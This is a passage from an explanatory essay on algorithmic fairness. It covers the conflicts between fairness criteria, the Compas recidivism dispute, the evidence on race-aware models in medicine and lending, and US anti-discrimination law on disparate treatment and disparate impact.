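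This follows from simple algebra. Let u be the average score among people with the outcome and v the average among people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so p = p × u + (1 − p) × v, and therefore v = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − u). For base rates of 50% and 20%, this gives v = 1 − u and v = (1 − u) / 4. If u and v are the same in both groups, as the other two conditions require, both equations hold only when u is 1 and v is 0, which is perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, a system can meet all three conditions without perfect prediction, but it won't necessarily do so. One way to meet them is to give everyone the base rate as their score, but that is useless for telling people apart.

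The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If the conditions hold to within a small error, the data must be close to one of the two exceptions.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR. The system would then flag people with and without the outcome at the same rate.

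The theorems apply only when both conditions concern the same score or the same yes-or-no decision, so a lender could keep a calibrated score and require equalised odds only for the decisions based on it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar that establishes when a calibrated score allows such decisions. With an existing score, equalising the error rates usually requires a different threshold for each group, so the decision depends on group membership.

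Passing more tests does not prove a system is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that whenever two groups' data differ, a system can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another, even if the base rates are equal. The theorem counts any difference in group averages, however trivial, as a possible violation, so it shouldn't worry builders much in practice. But it does mean they need a reason to care about a particular measure.

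### The Compas dispute

Compas is a questionnaire-based tool from the company Northpointe that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants, after matching scores from Broward County, Florida, to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts for people with two years of follow-up. A flag here means a score of 5 or above (medium or high risk), and the outcome is a new arrest within two years.

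| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False positive share | 22% | 14% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Compas had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it had given low scores to white defendants far more often than to Black defendants.

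Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias and argued that Compas met predictive parity. ProPublica's own counts largely support the parity claim, since Compas's flags were right 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white ones.

Researchers outside the company also defended the score. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel compared defendants in the same risk band. Police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% of those with medium scores, and 73% and 75% of those with high scores. The researchers objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high bands and tested the tool on people awaiting trial, although its makers designed these scales for people on probation. They said they were not endorsing Compas or its use in sentencing.

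Merging the medium and high risk bands doesn't account for the disparity in error rates. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the disparity grew, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk. The objection to ProPublica's sample of pretrial defendants is stronger, although Broward County did use the scores mainly for pretrial decisions.

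Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denied this, citing its statistical adjustment for differences in reoffending. It estimated that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending. But no such adjustment changes how base rates affect false positive rates. With identical true positive rates and PPVs for the two groups, the base rates alone would have made the Black false positive rate 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because Compas correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. A tool with equal PPVs and this accuracy could not have avoided a large gap, though the gap could have been somewhat smaller.

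So each side had correctly calculated a different figure. ProPublica quoted the view that the score might be unbiased to a judge passing sentence but biased to a defendant. A judge wants to know how likely a high-scoring person is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get a high score anyway.

Chouldechova showed that if a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average extra penalty for people in one group who would not be rearrested, compared with such people in another group, is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward figures, a rule that added a year in jail for flagged defendants would give Black defendants who would not be rearrested about two and a half more months, on average, than their white counterparts.

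Both sides also relied on arrests to measure reoffending. Chouldechova notes that, in FBI statistics of the time, US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants counted as harmless had probably offended without getting caught. As in the bail records, uneven policing could distort the comparison between groups.

### Unequal errors under a single standard

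Even with perfect labels, unequal error rates are doubtful evidence of unfairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this problem infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the decision threshold, whereas the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness concern whether everyone faces the same standard at the margin.

Suppose that a lender's scores are exactly right and that it flags everyone whose risk of default is above 50%. In the first group, 600 people have a 60% risk and 400 have a 10% risk. In the second, 200 people have a 60% risk and 800 have a 10% risk. The lender flags the 600 and the 200, of whom 240 and 80 would have repaid. In total, 600 people in the first group and 800 in the second would have repaid, so the false positive rates are 40% and 10%, even though everyone faced the same standard. To equalise the rates, the lender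 would have to avoid flagging three-quarters of the first group's high-risk applicants or flag a third of the second group's low-risk ones.

The philosopher Brian Hedden made a similar argument in 2021 using coins. Each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and enters one of two rooms. A system reads the marks and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. The system seems perfectly fair to both rooms, but if the rooms have different mixes of coins, it can violate nearly all the statistical criteria, though it still satisfies calibration.

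Predictive parity has the same weakness. PPVs can differ between groups even when the same standard applies to everyone, as default rates do in the example from Coots and colleagues. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) therefore compares how often people in each group who score exactly at the threshold have the outcome.

One reply is that a single standard does not settle who is harmed by mistakes. *Classification* notes the concern that error rates tend to be higher for groups that are already disadvantaged, and says that publishing the rates gives decision makers a reason to collect better data.

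The point about data also weakens the comparison with coins, because an applicant's "60% risk" depends on what the lender knows, while a coin's chance of heads is a property of the coin. Better information might separate the first group's 600 high-risk applicants into 360 who will almost certainly default and 240 who almost certainly won't. The lender could then lend to the 240 without changing its standard. If the lender has much more information about one group than the other, it is partly responsible for the gap in errors.

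A single risk threshold also isn't always the best rule when people respond to it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* describes a model by Jung and colleagues in which people decide whether to break a law partly based on how likely the system is to flag them. In this model, if the evidence about guilty and innocent people looks the same in both groups, the rule that minimises crime gives both groups equal error rates.

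These replies give a builder good reason to investigate an error gap, starting with the label and the quality of each group's data, but the gap still isn't proof of discrimination.

### How much the conflict matters in practice

The theorems are about exact equality, which few builders need. If the base rates in the worked example were 30% and 20% instead of 50% and 20%, a system with a TPR and PPV of 80% in both groups would have false positive rates of 8.6% and 5%. A builder who tolerates a five-point gap would see no conflict. But the choice of measure matters, because people who lack the outcome would still be 1.7 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

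The original example is harder. Giving group A a true positive rate of 77.5% and a positive predictive value of 82.5%, and swapping the two values for group B, would still leave false positive rates of about 16% for A and 6% for B.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied how much room such tolerances create. They first looked at false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. If all three may differ by up to γ between groups and the base rates differ by ε, the share of all possible combinations of the two error rates that will work is

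4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

With a five-point tolerance and a 20-point difference in base rates, that is 75%. But equal accuracy is a weak requirement. Compas's predictions were correct for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants.

The stricter version, with PPV in place of accuracy, has no simple formula, so Bell and colleagues counted solutions on a grid. They found 3,640 with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, there were still many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points, particularly if both rates were near 50%.

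They then searched five real data sets for selections of people that nearly equalised all three figures without lowering the PPV. In Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, such a selection existed whatever share of people the system flagged. In data from a Ukrainian school test in German, where 27% of rural pupils and 9% of urban pupils had the outcome, no such selection existed. In a diabetes data set with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, selections existed only when the system flagged between 5% and 10% of people. Flagging fewer people generally helps, because the system can select only the most certain cases.

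The search used the true outcomes to pick people, so it showed that a fair selection existed but not that a model could find it from the information available beforehand. Splitting people into smaller groups, such as by race and sex together, tends to widen the differences in base rates and leave less room for a fair selection.

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) is closer to real use. It reports that improving fairness reduced accuracy very little in several public programmes with limited resources. But it examines whether accuracy falls when a builder equalises the chance that people in need get help, not whether two fairness criteria can be met at the same time.

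Newer results also support accepting a small gap between groups. In simulations, *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) removed almost half of the gap while losing about a quarter as much accuracy as removing all of it would. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that partly removing group information from the data can preserve some predictive power, though the loss grows as the groups' base rates diverge.

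Where groups differ a lot, the choice of criterion still has large effects. *Classification* applied several rules to US credit scores for 174,047 people, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. Under the most profitable thresholds, Asian applicants who would repay were twice as likely to get a loan as Black applicants who would repay. Under equal approval rates, Black applicants who would fall seriously behind were more than three times as likely to get a loan as Asian applicants who would fall seriously behind, which may harm those Black applicants.

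### Matching the criterion to the decision

The choice of criterion depends partly on whether the decision punishes people or helps them, who suffers from its mistakes, how trustworthy the labels are, and whether capacity is fixed. False positives do the most direct harm when a flag leads to punishment, and false negatives do when it leads to help. Criteria that depend on labels are only as reliable as those labels. When capacity is fixed, giving one person a place takes it from someone else, so any adjustment leaves some people worse off. Bell and colleagues recommend discussing the choice with the people the system affects, because no formula can decide how much each kind of harm matters.

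A benefit fraud investigation burdens everyone investigated, including honest claimants selected by mistake, so an equal false positive rate across groups is the natural aim. The office can't calculate that rate from its ordinary files, because it never learns how many of the people it didn't investigate were honest. But it can calculate the false positive share from the inspected cases and the size of each group, and Amsterdam chose this measure for its welfare model. In the worked example, the shares were 10% for group A and 4% for group B.

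The false positive share can hide a serious problem in a group where most people have broken the rules. If 900 of 1,000 members had broken them and the office flagged everyone, it would wrongly flag all 100 honest members, but the share would be only 10%. So an office that uses this measure should also do enough random checks to estimate the false positive rate. These checks also test the labels. Because the number of inspectors is fixed, fewer visits to one group will mean more visits to others, so the office should compare how often visits to each group find a breach.

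In medical screening, a flag leads to further examination and perhaps treatment, so the worst mistake is usually missing someone who is ill. That is a reason to choose equal opportunity. Demographic parity would be a poor choice where a disease is truly more common in one group, since equal referral rates would mean missing more sick people in that group or sending more healthy people from other groups for tests. The score should also be calibrated in each group, so that a doctor can read it the same way for every patient.

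False positives still matter if the next step is painful or risky. If the records count only diagnosed illness, the true positive rate will look too good for a group that seldom sees a doctor, so the clinic needs to examine some people who tested negative. If the clinic has spare capacity, it can lower the threshold for a group whose sick members it has been missing without turning anyone else away. With only 50 appointments for 200 sick people, the true positive rate can't exceed 25%, and equal opportunity means giving the sick people in each group the same one-in-four chance of an appointment.

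Errors in a job shortlist harm good applicants who don't get an interview. Equal opportunity would protect them if the employer could identify them. But the employer has performance ratings only for people it hired, and those ratings record managers' opinions. Demographic parity doesn't require such ratings, and Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment. It also resembles the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that compares selection rates.

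An employer can apply demographic parity to all applicants or only to those who meet a genuine requirement. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 20 interviews, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women hold a licence the job requires. Under the first method, the employer would interview ten licensed men and ten licensed women, giving licensed men a one-in-six chance and licensed women a one-in-four chance. Under the second, it would interview 12 men and eight women, giving every licensed applicant a one-in-five chance. If the job doesn't need the licence, the second method would conceal the discrimination that the requirement causes.

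Equal selection rates don't show whether the employer chose carefully within each group, and adjusted data can make a system look fairer than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites research by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study, an experiment that tests how employers treat comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

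## Deciding whether group membership should count

After choosing a fairness criterion, a builder still has to decide whether the model may use group membership to meet it. A group-blind model gives two people with the same file the same score, while a group-aware model can score them differently because it treats membership as information about risk. A builder can also use membership later, by setting a different threshold for each group, but the choice here concerns the score. US lending law forbids group-aware scores, while medicine has used them for years, so most of the evidence comes from medicine.

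### One formula for two groups

Suppose 1,000 new people apply to Dana's lender, 800 from the majority and 200 from an ethnic minority. A simple model's only input is whether each applicant missed a payment on an earlier loan. Among applicants who didn't, 10% of each group would default, but among those who did, the default rate differs between the groups.

| Applicants with a missed payment | Number | Would default | Risk |
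|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 200 | 84 | 42% |
| Minority | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Both groups | 300 | 102 | 34% |

A group-blind model scores all 300 at 34. The lender's threshold is 30, so it flags all of them, including 82 minority applicants who would repay. The score is exactly right for the 300 as a whole, but it is closer to the majority applicants' risk because there are more of them. A group-aware model would score majority applicants at 42 and minority applicants at 18, and the lender would flag only the majority applicants.

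Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for group membership would not fix this. An ordinary linear model with such an adjustment, fitted to these figures, gets the minority's average right, but it scores minority applicants at 27% if they missed a payment and 1% if they didn't. The true figures are 18% and 10%. The model needs an interaction term, which lets a missed payment count for less in one group than in the other.

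*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that group data can make predictions worse for some groups. It compares two models trained to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, only one of which used age group and sex. Adding these cut the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. That increase is only about three more women misclassified, but the problem also appeared in the test data.

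### When one group's records are worse

A feature can predict differently across groups because staff record it less reliably for one of them. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this with family history of colorectal cancer, using data on 77,836 adults from 12 states in the American South-East, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white ones to report a relative with the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), yet they later developed the cancer slightly more often.

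White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of developing the cancer within ten years, but a reported family history made no detectable difference among Black participants. This is probably because "no known family history" is less reassuring in a Black patient's file, where it more often means that nobody asked or that the patient didn't know. A race-blind model, which treats the entry the same way in every file, underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones.

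The researchers then added race to the model and let family history count differently for each group. The Black share of the riskiest half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. But the chance that the model ranked someone who developed the cancer above someone who didn't rose only slightly, from 60.6% to 61.3%.

Poor records probably don't explain the whole shift. The new model also gave Black participants with no known family history 38% higher odds than similar white participants, which the researchers attributed to several causes, including access to care and screening. But family history still predicted less for Black participants after the researchers adjusted for education, income and insurance. Including race is also a partial correction at best, since it raises the estimate for every Black patient with a blank entry and can't show which of them has a relative with cancer.

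### How many decisions change

A model can be badly wrong about a group's risk and still lead to the right decision for most people in that group. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on about 18,000 Americans to estimate diabetes risk from age and body mass index, without race. Among Asian people given a 1% risk, about 2% had diabetes, while among white people given a 2% risk, just under 1.5% did. Guidelines suggest a blood test above 1.5%, so the model would miss some Asian patients who should be tested and send some white patients for a test they don't need.

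Even so, adding race left the recommendation unchanged for 84% of Asian, 93% of white, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black people. Those whose recommendation did change had little at stake. The researchers assumed that finding a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a test, so a person with risk p gains

70p − 1

from being tested, measured in test costs. This is zero when p is 1/70, or about 1.4%. If a test costs $100, someone with a 2% risk gains $40 from having one. Averaged over everybody, using race was worth about $1.50 a person, and just under $8 for Asian people.

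In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for three more diseases. The last two columns of the table are per 10,000 people. One unit is the benefit, before subtracting costs, of treating or screening one person who has the disease.

| Disease | Same decision with and without race | Net benefit of the race-blind model | Extra benefit from using race |
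|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

These figures depend on the existing race-aware models being accurate. The team made the race-blind versions by averaging the race-aware scores, and a model built without race from the start might do better. Even a small average difference can affect many people across a country.

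The gains are small because doctors set these thresholds at the point where a patient has as much to lose as to gain. That doesn't hold when resources are scarce. If only the riskiest quarter of people could get statins, using race would gain Black patients about 80 units per 10,000, compared with at most 17 for any group in the ordinary case. The argument doesn't transfer well to lending either, because a lender at the threshold is indifferent between granting and refusing the loan, but the decision still matters to Dana.

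### When the label is someone's past decision

If the label is biased, group membership can help a model reproduce the bias. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained models on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to predict which patients staff would admit. Accuracy was 76.8% with or without race. But with race included, the model identified 43.2% of admitted Black patients, down from 53.5%, and 38.9% of admitted Hispanic patients, down from 48.9%. It identified a slightly larger share of admitted white patients.

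The hospital had admitted 43% of white patients and 29% of Black patients, and the model that used race reproduced that difference in its predictions. Licoppe and colleagues warn that such a model could delay care, and suggest that race may be better suited to auditing than to prediction. Their data can't show whether Black patients needed admission less often or the hospital admitted too few of them. The race-aware scores would be a modest improvement in the first case but would perpetuate unequal treatment in the second.

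*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that predict whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. In one comparison, adding race to a logistic regression raised the false positive rate from 56% to 65% for Black patients and lowered it from 39% to 35% for white patients, but barely changed how well the model ranked patients.

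### The case for blindness

The simplest argument against counting group membership is that people with the same file should get the same answer. The group-aware lender flags a majority applicant but automatically lends to a minority applicant with an identical payment record. Counting group membership also doesn't always favour the group people expect. In an audit of an online lending platform by Coots and colleagues, a model that used race and gender would have approved 3 percentage points fewer Black applicants and 1.5 points more women. Coots and colleagues reply that ignoring group membership breaks a different rule of equal treatment, that equally creditworthy people should pay similar prices. The platform's blind model overcharged women.

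Hiding group membership makes more sense when the concern is that a human decision-maker may be prejudiced. California requires prosecutors to make some charging decisions from police reports with race, skin tone and names blacked out. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* tested a redaction tool that also removes details such as hairstyles and neighbourhoods.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) reports that what remained after redaction supported little more than a weak guess about the suspect's race. Redaction removes a cue that might trigger a human reader's prejudice. Deleting a column from a model's inputs achieves less, because the model has no prejudice to trigger and can still pick up proxies for the deleted information.

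Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) argue in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* that algorithms using race as a proxy for biology have led to unjust and harmful treatment, and they want doctors to consider social and environmental causes instead. Charles Manski argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that estimating risk requires only a statistical association, not a causal link. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) adds that critics of using race haven't explained why a social category should be unfit for prediction. These arguments are convincing about accuracy but don't deal with stigma. A patient who sees race on a risk calculator may conclude that the disease is in their genes. The medical benefit of including race is often small, so a modest loss of trust could outweigh it.

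Most Americans don't seem to object to doctors using race. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,750 adults, and 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. Opposition was higher among Black (29%) and Hispanic (30%) respondents than among white and Asian ones (17% each). While 31% were uncomfortable with a doctor using race without asking, only 8% were uncomfortable if the doctor explained how and why. Fewer than one in ten had ever been told that race played a part in their care.

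The categories are also crude. The Boston hospital's records contained 33 entries for race and ethnicity, which Licoppe and colleagues reduced to five by taking the first word of each. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) points out that studies, official statistics and clinics classify people differently, so a patient may belong to one group in the research data and another at the clinic. Crude categories make group data less useful, but they don't make a model that ignores group membership any more accurate.

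### The case for awareness

A single formula fitted to all groups mostly fits the largest one, so its errors tend to fall on smaller groups. In experiments, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) found that models that weren't given group membership were miscalibrated whenever the outcome still depended on it after accounting for the other inputs. Adding group membership restored calibration. But a small group may have too few cases for a reliable estimate of its own. Greater accuracy also doesn't always benefit the group, as the fall in Black loan approvals shows.

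Unequal data quality is a more specific reason to count group membership, and the cancer study is good evidence for it. Clinics could instead take better family histories, and Zink and colleagues agree that medicine needs better data, but a patient deciding about screening this year can't wait for it. However, an adjustment that works may leave nobody with a reason to fix the records.

Taking group membership into account might also help remedy past exclusion. Coots and colleagues note that some researchers treat race as a marker of exposure to racism, so that using it can direct care to people harmed by discrimination. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states developed race-aware rules for allocating scarce treatments. But an accurate prediction helps a disadvantaged group only when its members have the greater need. An agency that wants to make up for past exclusion should adopt that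 as an explicit goal and defend it, because a risk model could just as easily work against that goal.

### Using the person's circumstances instead

Group membership often stands in for a fact that nobody collected. Suppose the lender asks the 300 applicants why they missed a payment, and finds that many minority applicants work for employers who sometimes pay wages late.

| Reason for the missed payment | Majority | Minority | Would default | Risk |
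|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages arrived late | 40 | 80 | 12 | 10% |
| Ran out of money | 160 | 20 | 90 | 50% |

The risk of default for each reason is the same in both groups, so knowing an applicant's ethnicity doesn't improve the prediction once the lender knows the reason. The group-aware model would have approved 100 of these applicants, of whom 18 would default, while a model that uses the reason would approve 120, of whom 12 would default. It would also stop penalising the 40 majority-group applicants whose wages came late.

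Real data are rarely this simple. Coots and colleagues added inputs such as income, insurance, family history and food security to their race-blind diabetes model, and it was still miscalibrated. In lending, they say it isn't clear which information would close the gap or whether a lender could collect it. Other inputs can still account for much of the difference between groups. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event, a difference of about 15 percentage points. If the model dropped race but kept its other predictors, it would understate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points.

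Whatever replaces group membership should describe the individual where possible. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes newer American heart-risk equations that leave out race and include a measure of deprivation in the patient's postal area. The developers report that these equations work acceptably for Black patients. But an area's average can be wrong about an individual, and if Dana's lender used postcodes, it would bring back the proxy that caused the original trouble. Measuring the person directly avoids this. For example, a revised kidney-function equation replaced race with a blood marker.

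Collecting better information about people takes away some of their privacy. In a survey by Diao and colleagues, 39% of respondents were uncomfortable with a cancer-risk tool using their income and 22% with it using their postal area, compared with 9% for race. A lender that asks why someone missed a payment may learn about an illness, a divorce or a prison sentence. It can reduce the intrusion by asking only people who missed a payment and by storing a broad category instead of the full explanation.

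Checking applicants' reasons also takes staff time. If each answer takes 20 minutes to check against a payslip or bank statement, 300 applicants require 100 hours. Without such checks, applicants will soon learn that saying "my wages were late" gets them a loan. The lender's old files don't contain reasons, so it would also have to lend for a year or two before it knew how much risk went with each one.

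### Working through the choice

A builder can begin by checking a blind model's calibration in each group, provided the label is sound. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines the gap at a score z as

δ(z) = E[Y | Z = z, G = 1] − E[Y | Z = z, G = 0]

Here Y is the outcome, Z is the score and G is the group. With the minority as group 1, the lender's gap at a score of 34 is 18% − 42%, or −24 points. The margin of error for samples of this size is about ten points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

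The next step is to find out why the feature behaves differently, because the reason determines whether the adjustment will work elsewhere. Coots and colleagues discuss a score that predicts a lower risk of death for Black patients hospitalized with heart failure. One possible reason is that Black patients admitted to the hospitals used to develop the score had better access to heart specialists than most. If so, the score could underestimate the risk at a hospital where Black patients lack that access.

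If the cause is a missing fact, the builder should try to measure it. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) describes a way to do this and applies it to lung-function equations. Researchers look for individual measurements that account for the difference between groups, build models that use them instead of race, and compare those models with the race-adjusted version on data from the same source and from other sources.

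If a gap remains, the builder can run the blind and aware models on the same people and count the decisions that change. At the lender, 100 of the 1,000 applicants would no longer be flagged. Of these, 82 would get a loan they can repay and 18 would default, which costs the lender money and may also hurt the borrowers. No other decisions change unless the number of loans is fixed. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose that, at minimum, a model that uses group data should give no group less accurate predictions than it would get from the blind model or from the version meant for another group. Checking this requires training only one extra model.

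Even a builder who chooses a blind model needs group data to test it. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) warns that organisations that don't measure race and ethnicity at all will leave important biases undetected. Where the law allows it, the lender can keep ethnicity in a separate file that neither the model nor the loan officers can access. An organisation that can't collect this data may have to estimate it, as the lending platform did, and accept less certain results.

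## What the law requires and forbids

A builder can break discrimination law through a system's effects or by trying to correct them. Suppose an employer's screening model rejects women far more often than men. The rejected women may have a claim if the employer keeps the model without a good reason, but the rejected men may have a stronger one if the employer adds points to every woman's score to close the gap. Since 2025, the US federal government has turned against claims based on a system's effects, while several states have been strengthening them.

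### Treating people differently

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to act against anyone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate statutes protect disabled people and workers aged 40 or over. In a disparate treatment case, the claimant has to show that the characteristic influenced the decision. The employer need not have been hostile, and cannot defend the decision by showing that the characteristic predicts something. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to make larger pension contributions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but ruled against the employer, because the Act protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man.

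By the same reasoning, a hiring model that raises or lowers people's scores because of their sex is unlawful even if those scores are perfectly calibrated. US lending rules also prohibit using race or sex in credit scores.

Removing the ethnicity column doesn't rule out a discrimination claim. If Dana's lender added six points for the northern postcode to keep minority borrowers out, that would be disparate treatment, even though its model never used ethnicity. If the lender had no such motive, a claimant would have to rely on disparate impact.

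Public agencies are also bound by the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. An agency that uses race has to pass strict scrutiny, which means showing that it has a compelling interest and that its rule is narrowly drawn. Private lenders and employers are bound mostly by statutes.

### Challenging a neutral rule

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded more Black applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were still unlawful. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

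*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a claim that reaches trial. A hypothetical employer has 340 interviews to offer and uses a model that deducts points for career gaps.

| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| With the deduction | 240 of 600 (40%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
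| Without it | 210 of 600 (35%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) |

First, the claimant has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity, so the 15-point gap alone isn't enough. Rerunning the model without the deduction cuts the gap to 2.5 points, which is good evidence that the deduction causes most of it. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, Title VII lets the claimant challenge the whole process as one practice, which could matter a great deal for an opaque model.

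The employer then has to show that the deduction is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, the employer is expected to do this with a validation study. For a predictive model, that would usually mean data showing that its scores correlate with important parts of the work. The selective labels problem also applies to this data, and if the performance records are managers' opinions, the study may only show that the scores match the managers' bias.

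Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a "less discriminatory alternative" that the employer refuses to adopt. Such an alternative would serve the employer equally well with less disparity. Here it might be the same model without the deduction, if the people it selects do the job equally well. Builders can often find such a model, because many models with almost the same accuracy differ in whom they select.

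So a disparity is lawful if the practice that causes it is justified and nobody can identify a better one. The employer that never tested its deduction is in a weak position at the second step, whatever it intended.

### Which corrections are at risk

Two Supreme Court decisions dominate the debate about corrections, although neither concerned software. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better than others, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer may take a race-based step to avoid liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose such a suit, and New Haven had no such basis.

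The majority also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone regardless of race. Retraining a model before launch therefore looks much safer than cancelling a shortlist after seeing who is on it. This distinction is harder to apply when the builder retrains the model every month on live decisions.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended the use of race as a factor in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court relied on equal protection and on Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The decision did not interpret Title VII, but it showed the Court's hostility to racial preferences, which may influence lower courts in employment cases.

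In 1991, long before either decision, Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring system that sets a lower threshold for one group, as some of the fairness criteria described earlier would require, conflicts with that ban. A vendor could argue that a model's score isn't a "test", but I doubt many employers would want to risk a lawsuit over it.

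Scholars disagree about corrections that fall short of this. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the strict view, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because the change leaves someone worse off. On this view, Dana's lender could break the law by dropping the postcode to approve more minority applicants.

Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) argues that a designer can take race into account in some modeling choices without treating any white applicant worse, for example by checking whether a label is less accurate for one group. Kim reasons that nobody is entitled to the results of the flawed first version, so replacing it takes away nothing that the law protects. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) argues that building a race-aware constraint into a model is disparate treatment, but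 that older decisions allowing voluntary affirmative action could justify it. That justification looks narrower now, since the Office of Legal Counsel reads later cases as allowing race-based decisions only to remedy specific instances of past discrimination.

*Ricci* supports Kim's view where the builder makes the change before anyone is scored. The strict view of neutral changes has weaker support than its tone suggests, since one of the authorities cited for it is a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case. It also fits poorly with the third step of a disparate impact claim, where an employer that refuses an equally good alternative risks a finding of discrimination. The employer can't recognise that alternative without comparing results by group. The safest course is to have a reason for the change that doesn't depend on race or sex, such as evidence that career gaps don't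 predict performance, and to write it down at the time.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

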